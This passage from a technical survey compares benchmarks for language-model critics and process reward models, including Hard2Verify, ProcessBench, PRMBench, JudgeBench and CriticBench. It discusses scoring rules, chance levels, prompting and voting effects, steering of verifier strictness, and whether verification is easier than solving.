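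The marking rule is strict in two ways. A true statement counts as wrong if the solution doesn't justify it properly, for example by citing a theorem without meeting its conditions. A step that rests on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, even if its own logic is sound, as with step 3 of the cosine solution. Pandit and colleagues follow olympiad practice, where only a complete solution gets full marks, whereas teachers who allow "error carried forward" would accept a sound step that follows from a mistake.

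PRMBench doesn't seem to follow this rule. Its first wrong step comes, on average, around the eighth of 13, but only about two steps per item count as wrong, so most of the steps after the first error must count as correct. A critic that did well on one benchmark could lose points on the other by applying the same definition of a wrong step.

The rule also makes the 780 wrong steps less informative than 780 independent ones would be. Each flawed solution contains about five, and a critic's verdicts on them are often correlated, because a critic that spots an early error can reject every step built on it, while one that misses it may accept them all. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 158, the number of flawed solutions. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole solutions instead of steps, and got margins of 3 to 7 points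 for most single models.

### Weak verifiers approve almost everything

The table shows some of the 2025 results for judging every step, in percent.

| Verifier | Accuracy on correct steps | Accuracy on flawed steps | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 |
| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 |
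| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 |

Strong and weak verifiers differ almost entirely in their accuracy on flawed steps. As verifiers get weaker, this accuracy falls towards zero, while their accuracy on correct steps rises slowly towards 100%. Llama-3.3-70B approved about nine in ten flawed steps.

Pandit and colleagues read the replies of Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, and found that it tended to accept claims the solution hadn't proved. In one solution to a problem from the 2023 IMO shortlist, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials are equal at a single value, then treated them as equal everywhere, so that their coefficients had to match. That doesn't follow, since x² and 2x are both 4 when x is 2 but are different polynomials. The human annotators rejected the step, while Seed-OSS-36B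 approved it without mentioning the error.

Scores also depend on which model wrote the solutions. The three models that wrote them were also tested as verifiers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Its 68 flawed solutions are 43% of the total. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst on Gemini's errors. The same verifiers would probably score lower on a set written entirely by stronger models.

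### The wrong chance level for finding the first error

Hard2Verify also includes the first-error task, on which Pandit and colleagues report that even the best PRMs score well below random guessing. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, drops to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The researchers set the chance level at 50, assuming that a guesser gets half of the correct solutions and half of the flawed ones right.

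That assumption works for yes-or-no verdicts on steps, but not for naming a step. With an average of 9.3 steps, a critic that picks at random among the steps and −1 is right about one time in ten, whether or not the solution has an error. Its balanced F1 is about 10. As on ProcessBench, a guesser can do slightly better by choosing how often to reply −1. The best possible result with *n* equally likely steps is

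2 / (1 + √*n*)²,

or about 12 for 9.3 steps.

By that standard, the Qwen PRM performs well above chance. It found the first error in 28% of the flawed solutions, compared with 11% for a critic that names a random step. First errors cluster in certain places, so a guesser that knew where they usually occur would do better than 11%, but nothing suggests it would get near 50%. The PRM's accuracy on correct solutions is much less certain. The published percentages imply that it was measured on only 18 of them, probably because the researchers set others aside to tune the PRM's threshold.

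Two PRMs from Skywork score below 12, as does Llama-3.3-70B, with 2.5. Llama replied that there was no error in nearly every case rather than guessing, so it scored 97.6% on correct solutions and 1.3% on flawed ones. The PRM's drop from 78.3 to 37.3 is still large and shows that a good score on ProcessBench doesn't carry over to harder proofs.

### Longer reasoning, voting and pooling

Pandit and colleagues tested longer reasoning on three models, and it improved verification for all of them. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its balanced F1 on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller gpt-oss-20B improved from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5's score rose by about 12% relative to its low-effort score.

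Majority voting barely changed the score when Pandit and colleagues drew up to 16 low-effort answers from gpt-oss-20B and took the most common verdict on each step. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so a model gains more from thinking longer about each step than from checking the proof several times quickly.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, offer another explanation, which is that a subtle error may escape most readings. Suppose that one reading catches a certain error 30% of the time, raises a false alarm on a sound proof 2% of the time, and is independent of other readings. These numbers are invented. With nine readings:

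| Rule for rejecting a proof | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading objects | 30% | 2% |
| Most of nine readings object | 10% | almost 0% |
| At least one of nine objects | 96% | 17% |

Voting makes this critic worse at finding the error, because most of its readings miss it. Huang and colleagues call the last rule pessimistic verification. In their most efficient version, the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. They tested GPT-5-mini on 1,000 IMO-level proofs graded by people, counting a proof as correct only if it received full marks. Accuracy on flawed proofs rose from about 66% to 82%, while accuracy on correct ones fell from 92% to 85%. Weaker models raised more false alarms, so the method suits critics whose objections are usually right.

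Wang, Singh and colleagues got a similar result on Hard2Verify with groups of models in which each model listed the flaws it found. A majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because the models seldom objected to exactly the same ones. Pooling all their objections gave most of the benefit of using a group. Having the models argue until they agreed worked better than pooling in four of the six groups and worse in two.

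Three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3 after such a discussion, while the best single copy scored 69.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 in one reading. The discussion used nearly eight times as many tokens as that reading but cost about a sixth as much, because the open model is much cheaper per token. The copies differed only through random sampling, so the critics in a group don't have to be different models.

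### Hard2Verify scores in 2026

Wang, Singh and colleagues mostly used their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific flaws and the steps they affect. Any step on the list counts as flagged, unless the critic calls the flaw neutral. The original prompt asks for a yes or no on every step. Comparing balanced F1 under the two prompts shows why scores from 2025 and 2026 don't line up neatly:

| Verifier | Original prompt | List of flaws |
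|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 69.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and its predecessor had different prompts, which may partly explain why the newer model appears to be much worse. A critic that lists flaws may cite only the step where a mistake occurs, whereas the labels also count the steps that depend on it as wrong. That would fit the results for Opus 4.6, which caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps, although about 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong. This can't be the full explanation, though, because GPT-5.4's score dropped only a little with the same prompt.

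Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 can be compared cleanly on the original prompt, and GPT-5.4 does no better. The benchmark still separates most of these models, so it isn't saturated, but none of them is among the strongest of late 2026.

### Grading proofs against human experts

Some newer tests have a critic give a grade instead of step labels, and compare it with an expert's grade. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduces a set of 435 model-written proofs that experts graded from 0 to 7. The best grader combined a strong reasoning model, a reference solution, a marking scheme and several runs. Its grades differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. When it picked the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices earned an average of 4.14 points. A simple accept-or-reject critic's choices earned 2.48, and choosing by the experts' grades would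 have earned 4.62.

Experts don't always agree either. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts grade 48 solutions, with planted errors, to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count much more than small ones. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The models' marks improved when they first argued for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then spent most of their effort comparing the most convincing arguments.

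A proof's mark also depends on its intended reader. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of seven model judges on university-level proofs, therefore uses two sets of criteria. One follows an undergraduate course and expects arguments from textbook definitions. The other lets a proof skip steps that are trivial to a specialist.

Critics are less reliable on research mathematics. *LemmaBench* (2026) takes lemmas from new papers and has models prove them. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proof. These figures are rough because there were only 10 to 20 proofs per model. The judge also made the opposite mistake, rejecting some proofs over imprecisions that a human reader would ignore.

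Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built two tests from research mathematics. The first contains 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the errors even after eight readings of each paper, and made several other objections per paper. Some of those objections may be right, since the labels include only errors that the papers' authors disclosed. The second test uses reports by mathematicians who refereed AI-written proofs of research problems, and a critic has to give the right reason for its objection. In one reading, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the 24 errors, and 76% of its objections matched one of them. The test has only 16 proofs, three of them correct, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

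### What formal checking replaces

Pandit and colleagues chose a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to illustrate problems whose solutions are hard to verify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

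If a proof is written in Lean, the Lean program can replace the critic in checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones, which is the main question in Hard2Verify. The program doesn't become less reliable as proofs get longer, and confident wording doesn't make it accept a gap.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. If someone translated the cosine problem from the first section into Lean but entered the angles in radians instead of degrees, Lean could certify a correct solution to the wrong problem. A human or a model has to compare the statement and its definitions with the original question. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but the proof answers the original question only if the two match.

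Lean also can't directly check an argument written in ordinary language. A formal proof shows that a theorem is true, but a student's or model's written proof of it may still be wrong. To check the written proof formally, someone has to translate it without fixing its mistakes or adding new ones. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formal libraries lacked much of modern mathematics and that translating a research result could take experts months or years. This obstacle is shrinking, since the Riemann proof shows that AI can now produce very large formal proofs. Most reasoning outside mathematics has no formal version.

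Barkallah and colleagues propose pseudo-formalization, which gives a proof the structure of a formal one without the guarantee of correctness. A model rewrites the proof in ordinary language as a set of short modules, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. It then checks each module separately, assuming the results that the module relies on. In one Hard2Verify solution, an early result is that a set can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma uses this result as if all nonzero members of the set had the same sign, which is a stronger claim. The model detected the difference when both statements were side by side in one module. On the refereed proofs, the method found 66% of the errors in one reading, up from 54%, and about the same share of its objections were justified.

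Formal checking can also supply the labels for a test of critics. In ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, models write, check and complete proofs in a very simple logical notation. A program tolerates small slips in notation and finds the first real error, so the labels don't depend on human annotators. However, the problems are abstract logic and equations, very different from the arguments in Hard2Verify. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation.

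## How design choices change a critic's score

A score of 70 means something different on each of the five main benchmarks, because they differ in almost every design choice.

| | CriticBench | JudgeBench | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 15 datasets in five domains | MMLU-Pro, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench | GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench, Omni-MATH | PRM800K | Ten recent mathematics competitions |
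| Generators | Eight GPT, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models | GPT-4o | Twelve Qwen and Llama models | GPT-4o, which altered correct solutions | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Task | Call an answer right or wrong | Pick the correct answer of two | Name the first wrong step | Label every step | Label every step, or name the first wrong one |
| Source of labels | Answer keys, program tests and GPT-4, with human review of disagreements | Answer keys, program tests and GPT-4o-mini | Three to five human experts per solution | GPT-4o, with a human check of 10% | Human experts, in four rounds |
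| Size | 3,825 answers | 350 pairs | 3,400 solutions | 6,216 solutions | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps |
| Score | Error-detection F1 | Share of pairs right in both orders | Balanced F1 | PRMScore | Balanced F1 |
| Score without skill | 50.8 (coin flip) or 68.1 (always "wrong") | 25 (coin flip) or 50 (fixed scores) | 13 to 18 at best | 50 at best | 50 on steps, 12 at best on first errors |
| Is solving the problem enough? | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Rarely |

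The last row is about critics that solve the problem themselves and compare final answers.

Any two benchmarks differ in many ways, so a gap between a critic's scores on them rarely has a single explanation. Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative.

### One set of solutions, three tasks

Pandit and colleagues use the Hard2Verify solutions for three tasks and report a balanced F1 for each:

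| Critic | Whole solution | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 41.5 | 60.3 | 26.0 |

A critic counts as rejecting a whole solution if it rejects any step. It can therefore get credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if it misses most of the wrong steps or rejects a correct step instead. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44% of the wrong steps but rejected 59% of the flawed solutions.

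False alarms have the opposite effect, because one is enough to reject a correct solution. GPT-5 approved 94% of the correct steps but only 86% of the correct solutions. Universal-PRM-7B rejected a fifth of the correct steps and approved only 5 of the 18 correct solutions in its test, so it scores lower on whole solutions than on steps.

The first-error scores come from a separate prompt that asks for a step number, so the drop in the last column reflects both a harder task and a different prompt. Pandit and colleagues also derive the first error from the step labels, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. GPT-5 scores 75.7 by that method. Its first-error score is 20 points below its whole-solution score, with about 14 of those points due to having to find the right step and 6 to the change of prompt. For gpt-oss-20B the gap is 38 points, of which 12 are due to the prompt.

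The published accuracies also show how often a critic rejects a flawed solution without correctly locating its first error. Based on its step labels, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but located the first error correctly in only 107. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 143 and located the first error in 81, and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 and located it in 38. These location mistakes wouldn't matter in a system that only discards bad solutions, but someone trying to repair a solution could start in the wrong place.

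### Asking for a step number or for every label

The table compares two ways of getting the location of the first error from a critic, using the same solutions and scoring rule. The first result comes from asking for the step number, and the second from deriving it from the critic's step labels. The counts are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Critic | Balanced F1 | Correct solutions approved (of 42) | First errors found (of 158) |
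|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 → 75.7 | 33 → 36 | 99 → 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 → 62.8 | 22 → 34 | 83 → 81 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45.3 → 57.8 | 22 → 38 | 63 → 67 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 45.2 → 33.6 | 37 → 41 | 48 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 → 38.6 | 34 → 41 | 41 → 38 |

The score rose for 12 of the 23 prompted models and fell for 11. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps strong models and can hurt weak ones. That may be true of GPT-5, which found eight more errors, but it doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found two fewer and gained ten points only because it rejected fewer correct solutions.

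A simpler explanation is that the step-label prompt makes critics more lenient. Nineteen of the 23 models approved more correct solutions with it, and only three approved fewer. This may be partly because the other prompt describes the task as "to identify the first incorrect step in the solution", which suggests that there is one, although it also allows the answer −1. Leniency helps a critic that had wrongly rejected many correct solutions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Seed-OSS-36B had rejected only five, so it had little to gain, and it missed a third of the errors it had found before.

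The choice of prompt also changes the ranking. gpt-oss-20B ranks tenth of the 23 models when prompted for a step number and sixth when prompted to label every step. But the set has only 42 correct solutions, so each one changes the accuracy on correct items by 2.4 points, and small differences in rank mean little. Pandit and colleagues recommend trying both prompts on each verifier.

Adding worked examples to the prompt made less difference on PRMBench, but it was enough to change which of two models scored higher. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 68.1 with no examples and 66.8 with two, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking went from 67.8 to 68.8. Gemini therefore leads by two points in the main results, which use two examples, but trails by 0.3 without them.

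### Harder problems and stronger generators

On ProcessBench, most critics do worse as problems get harder. The table gives balanced F1 from the 2024 results. Its last row is calculated from the number of flawed solutions from each generator.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
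| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| *Flawed solutions by generators of 70B or more* | 18% | 31% | 45% | 47% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to critics' failure to generalise to harder problems. But the generators change too, as the last row shows. Small models wrote most of the flawed GSM8K solutions, since large ones seldom fail at grade-school arithmetic, while large models wrote nearly half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. The solutions also get longer, from about five steps to nearly nine, which gives a critic more places to go wrong. The added length lowers the best expected score from guessing by only five or six points, so it can't explain a drop as large as Skywork-PRM-7B's 50 points. The subset scores aren't enough to determine how much of the rest comes from the problems and how much from the generators.

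JudgeBench gives better evidence of the generator's effect. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from the same source datasets, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the responses instead of GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9% and took the lead. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude, the stronger reasoner, writes pairs that are harder to tell apart. Its much larger drop also suggests that judges do especially poorly on their own inconsistent answers. However, the two sets don't use the same questions, because the method keeps only those that the generator gets right on some tries and wrong on others.

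Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CriticBench, where critics judged the answers of weak models more accurately than those of strong ones. They suggest that weak models' mistakes are more obvious. This could also explain why Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch on Hard2Verify.

Changing the subject matter has less predictable effects. Song and colleagues used a method like PRMBench's to plant errors in biology, chemistry and physics solutions, and report that PRMs do worse there than in mathematics, though this isn't true of all of them. In the four categories that cover false or contradictory statements, Skywork-PRM-1.5B scored 64.9 in mathematics and 51.0 in biology, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.9 in mathematics and 80.6 in biology, despite its mathematical training. The biology solutions are also half as long as PRMBench's, and more than a third of their steps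 are wrong, compared with about a sixth, which makes it easier to get a high F1 for finding wrong steps.

### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

Scores drop most when the benchmark changes. On the first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B falls from 58.0 to 2.5.

Part of Llama's drop comes from how the scores are calculated. Its 58.0 is an average based on majority votes over eight answers, with grade-school problems given a quarter of the weight. On Omni-MATH alone, Llama scored 43.0 with voting and 41.3 with one greedy answer, the setting that Hard2Verify uses. Balanced F1 magnifies the remaining difference because Llama's accuracy on flawed Hard2Verify solutions is close to zero. With greedy answers, Llama located the first error in 27.1% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions but in only 2 of the 158 flawed Hard2Verify solutions.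 Its accuracy on correct solutions rose from 86.3% on Omni-MATH to 97.6% on Hard2Verify, so the plain average of the two accuracies fell by only about seven points, from 56.7 to 49.4.

Scores this close to zero are also unstable. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.4 for the same model on Hard2Verify. This is more than three times the original score, but corresponds to locating seven errors instead of two.

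The fall in the number of errors found is still real, and it has several possible causes that this comparison can't separate:

- The problems are harder, and most of them are open-ended.
- Stronger models wrote the solutions, so the errors may be subtler.
- Critics may have seen ProcessBench's older, public problems in training.
- The two benchmarks divide solutions into steps differently.
- The prompts differ, and annotators may have applied a stricter standard of justification.

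A cleaner test would have the older, weaker generators attempt the Hard2Verify problems, or GPT-5 attempt the ProcessBench ones, and give all the solutions to the same annotators.

Reward models show a similar gap between two pairwise tests. The reasoning section of RewardBench, a general test of reward models from 2024, pairs correct mathematical solutions with wrong ones and correct programs with buggy ones. Tan and colleagues report that the strongest model reaches 97% on that section, while the best reward model they tested on JudgeBench reaches 64%. Random guessing scores 50% on both, so the scoring doesn't explain the difference.

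Tan and colleagues suspect that the reward models had seen the RewardBench data, because its mathematics comes from PRM800K, a common training set. To avoid the same problem, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes every model trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results. But an overlap with PRM800K wouldn't explain high scores on the programs, and JudgeBench's pairs are also hard by design. The gap would probably be smaller without the overlap, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

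### Making a critic stricter

Several of these differences arise from strictness, meaning how readily a critic finds fault. Zhou and colleagues show that strictness can be changed directly inside a model, without retraining it or changing the prompt.

A verifier usually writes one paragraph about each step of a solution. Zhou and colleagues noticed that these paragraphs often seem to justify a verdict already reached, and suspected that the model leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before writing about it. They looked for this tendency in the model's hidden state at the line break before each paragraph. The hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer.

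To find it, they had the model check flawed solutions 16 times each and kept those where it sometimes found the error and sometimes approved everything. They then compared the hidden states just before the paragraph on the wrong step:

*d* = (average state before a correct rejection) − (average state before a wrong acceptance).

Adding *d* to the hidden state *h* at every later line break pushes the model towards rejection. The full formula is

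*h*′ = ‖*h*‖ · (*h* + α*d*) / ‖*h* + α*d*‖,

where α sets the strength of the push and the rest keeps the state at its original length. A second direction, built in the same way from correct solutions, makes the model more lenient.

On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strict direction made Qwen3-8B approve up to a third fewer flawed solutions, and the lenient direction cut false alarms by up to 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. The critiques changed along with the verdicts. In a solution to a problem about a stock of bandages, one step simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44. The unmodified model approved this step, while the stricter one redid the arithmetic and got the correct result, *x* + 59.

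Applying the push to every solution, though, mostly replaces one kind of mistake with the other. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues' method, VerifySteer, first uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's hidden states whether the solution is correct. The method then makes the model stricter if the solution looks wrong and more lenient if it looks right, and leaves uncertain cases alone. It also skips line breaks where the hidden state already points in the desired direction.

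On ProcessBench, VerifySteer raised Qwen3-8B's score from 69.9 to 72.3 and Qwen3-1.7B's from 25.1 to 29.7. On Hard2Verify's first-error task, one of the two critics gained more. FARE-20B is a version of gpt-oss-20B trained as an evaluator.

| Critic | Method | Accuracy on flawed items | Accuracy on correct items | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Basic prompt | 12.8 | 94.0 | 22.4 |
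| | Prompt that asks for more criticism | 18.0 | 78.6 | 29.1 |
| | Same prompt, majority of eight | 18.8 | 92.1 | 31.2 |
| | Same prompt, VerifySteer | 21.5 | 76.2 | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | Its own prompt | 28.5 | 76.2 | 41.5 |
| | Same prompt, majority of eight | 28.3 | 87.3 | 42.7 |
| | Same prompt, VerifySteer | 37.3 | 81.0 | 51.1 |

FARE-20B improved on both accuracies, locating 14 more errors and approving two more correct solutions, so it became a better critic and not just a stricter one. The extra information probably comes from the classifier, because pushing every solution in the same direction raised one accuracy and lowered the other. The classifier needs training on step labels from an automatic pipeline, but the verifier doesn't need training.

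The result for Qwen3-8B is less clear. Asking for more criticism raised its balanced F1 by almost seven points, because the model had been missing nearly all the errors. But the plain average of its two accuracies fell from 53.4 with the basic prompt to 48.3, and VerifySteer raised it only to 48.9. Someone who cares equally about correct and incorrect solutions could reasonably prefer the basic prompt, or the majority vote, which has the highest plain average at 55.5 but used about seven times as much computation as VerifySteer.

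### Choosing a test

| Question about the critic | Suitable test | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can it pick the correct answer from several candidates? | JudgeBench, or RewardBench 2 for strong models | A critic can pass by solving the problem |
| Can it reject wrong answers without rejecting right ones? | CriticBench's data | Report the two accuracies, since its F1 favours critics that object often |
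| Can it find where a solution first goes wrong? | ProcessBench, or Hard2Verify for strong models | Try both ways of asking |
| Which kinds of error does it miss? | PRMBench | Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones |
| Can it check a long proof that has no answer key? | Hard2Verify's step labels | Only 42 of the solutions are fully correct |
| Did a new prompt make it better or only stricter? | Any test that reports both accuracies | If only one of them rises, the answer depends on the relative cost of each mistake |

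## Whether checking a solution is easier than solving the problem

Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving it may take an hour. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from their product can be infeasible. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this a computational gap and traces it to the distinction between P and NP, roughly the problems that a computer can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly. The paper also describes a factual gap, such as that between recalling a name and recognising it in a list, and an aesthetic gap, such as that between writing like Shakespeare and admiring him.

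If checking is also easier than solving for language models, a weak critic could supervise a stronger generator, and people could use models they understand well to oversee ones they don't. If checking is just as hard, critics have to improve as fast as generators do.

A model might check solutions more accurately than it solves problems and still miss errors in a stronger model's solutions, because those errors are subtler. Comparing the two accuracies can also mislead, because random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no verdicts right but almost no open questions. Accuracy of 60% at checking can therefore show less skill than 50% at solving.

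### Solving and critiquing on CriticBench

Lin and colleagues had each model answer the CriticBench questions and critique a fixed set of answers to them. Across models, critique scores rise roughly linearly with question-answering scores. GPT-4 answered 74.3% of the questions correctly and had a critique F1 of 86.0, while LLaMA-2-7b scored 31.7% and 41.3. The exception is Phi-2, a small model trained on textbook-like data. It answered slightly more questions correctly than Vicuna-33b, but its critique F1 was 25.8, compared with 51.8 for Vicuna.

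They also report that models are better at critique than at generation in mathematics and code, and worse in algorithmic tasks. But generation is scored by accuracy and critique by F1, and in mathematics and code even a critic that always answers "wrong" gets a high F1. Critique would therefore look easier in those domains even if no model had any skill at it.

Models could critique answers to some questions they couldn't answer themselves. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that models have knowledge they don't express when answering, but many of these critiques could be lucky guesses. Models also sometimes answered a question correctly and then misjudged someone else's answer to it, which is harder to explain by luck. *S2J* (2025) calls this failure the "solve-to-judge gap". In its tests, models with similar problem-solving ability were also similarly good judges, which suggests that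 solving ability limits judging ability, but they often misjudged answers to problems they could solve.

Stronger models were generally better critics, but some weaker models matched or beat a stronger model's critique of its own answers. Both critics judged the same answers, so the share of wrong answers can't explain this. A difference in strictness could, because F1 rewards a critic that often marks answers wrong, and a model may seldom mark its own answers wrong.

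### Solvers and judges on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions directly and compared the results with their scores as judges. Each cell gives the model's accuracy as a solver, then as a judge, in percent.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 → 50.6 | 53.1 → 54.1 | 58.9 → 75.0 | 73.8 → 59.5 | 54.6 → 56.6 |
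| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 → 62.3 | 62.2 → 66.3 | 60.7 → 66.1 | 88.1 → 64.3 | 64.6 → 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 48.1 → 55.8 | 63.3 → 54.1 | 67.9 → 69.6 | 66.7 → 50.0 | 57.7 → 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 → 49.4 | 42.9 → 42.9 | 37.5 → 64.3 | 64.3 → 26.2 | 40.3 → 47.1 |

The Llama row swaps the solver's reasoning and maths scores, which the paper appears to have reversed. The paper gives 67.86% for reasoning and 63.27% for maths, but no whole number of the 98 reasoning questions comes to 67.86%, whereas 38 of the 56 maths questions does, and 62 of the 98 reasoning questions is 63.27%. After the swap, Llama's maths score is only one question higher as a judge than as a solver, instead of six points higher, and its reasoning score is nine points lower as a judge than as a solver.

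Tan and colleagues conclude that errors in maths are easier to spot and that code is harder to evaluate. All four models score lower when judging solutions to coding problems than when solving the problems themselves, by 14 to 38 points. In maths, only GPT-4o and Gemini score much higher as judges than as solvers, while Claude's lead as a judge is three questions.

The overall scores are close, but the two tasks have different rules. A judge sees each pair in both orders and loses credit if it changes its choice, whereas a solver answers only once. But guessing helps a judge much more than a solver. GPT-4o's solver score also depends on how the benchmark was made, because Tan and colleagues dropped the questions that GPT-4o always or never got right.

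We would expect these results, including the weakness in code, if the judges solve each question themselves and compare answers. The results may therefore mostly reflect how well the judges solve the questions rather than how well they check reasoning.

### Why Claude did badly on its own pairs

The selection of questions could produce much of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, so the drop is not clear evidence of a special weakness in self-criticism.

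Suppose a generator has probability *p* of answering a question correctly and tries it *k* times. The question enters the benchmark only if the tries include both a right and a wrong answer, which happens with probability

1 − *pᵏ* − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

With five tries, a question that the generator gets right half the time has a 94% chance of passing the filter, while one that it gets right 99% of the time has a 5% chance. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that the generator almost always gets right. If the same model then judges each pair by solving the question again for each order of the answers, it is right both times in 25% of cases for the first question and 98% for the second.

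GPT-4o's pairs include questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently but Claude finds easy. Few questions that Claude finds easy remain in the set built from its own responses, which can explain the drop in its accuracy there without assuming that it prefers its own writing. Such a preference couldn't favour the wrong response anyway, because Claude wrote both.

Claude's pairs also seem to be harder in general, since GPT-4o scored slightly lower on them than on its own pairs, even though the filter no longer put it at a disadvantage. Claude leads GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails it by 9.1 on Claude's. If the filter lowers each model's score on its own pairs by the same amount, that amount is roughly 8 points, and the two models are otherwise almost equally good judges. This estimate is uncertain because the sets are small and use different questions.

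### The low bar on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were better at checking their own solutions than at writing them. For each solution, they compared the share of steps that human experts marked correct (the solve rate) with the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the experts' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher for nearly every problem. This makes them optimistic that verifiers may not have to be as powerful as the best generators.

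The comparison sets a low bar, though. If *s* is the solve rate, *a* the accuracy on correct steps and *b* the accuracy on flawed steps, then

verification rate = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

A verifier that approves every step has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. A verifier can beat that rate by catching just a few errors, as long as it doesn't raise many false alarms. If fewer than half the steps in a solution are correct, even a coin flip would beat the solve rate on average.

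Davidson and colleagues correct for this in their own work by subtracting max(α, 1 − α) from a verifier's accuracy, where α is the share of wrong items. That is the score of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure of what a verifier adds in use:

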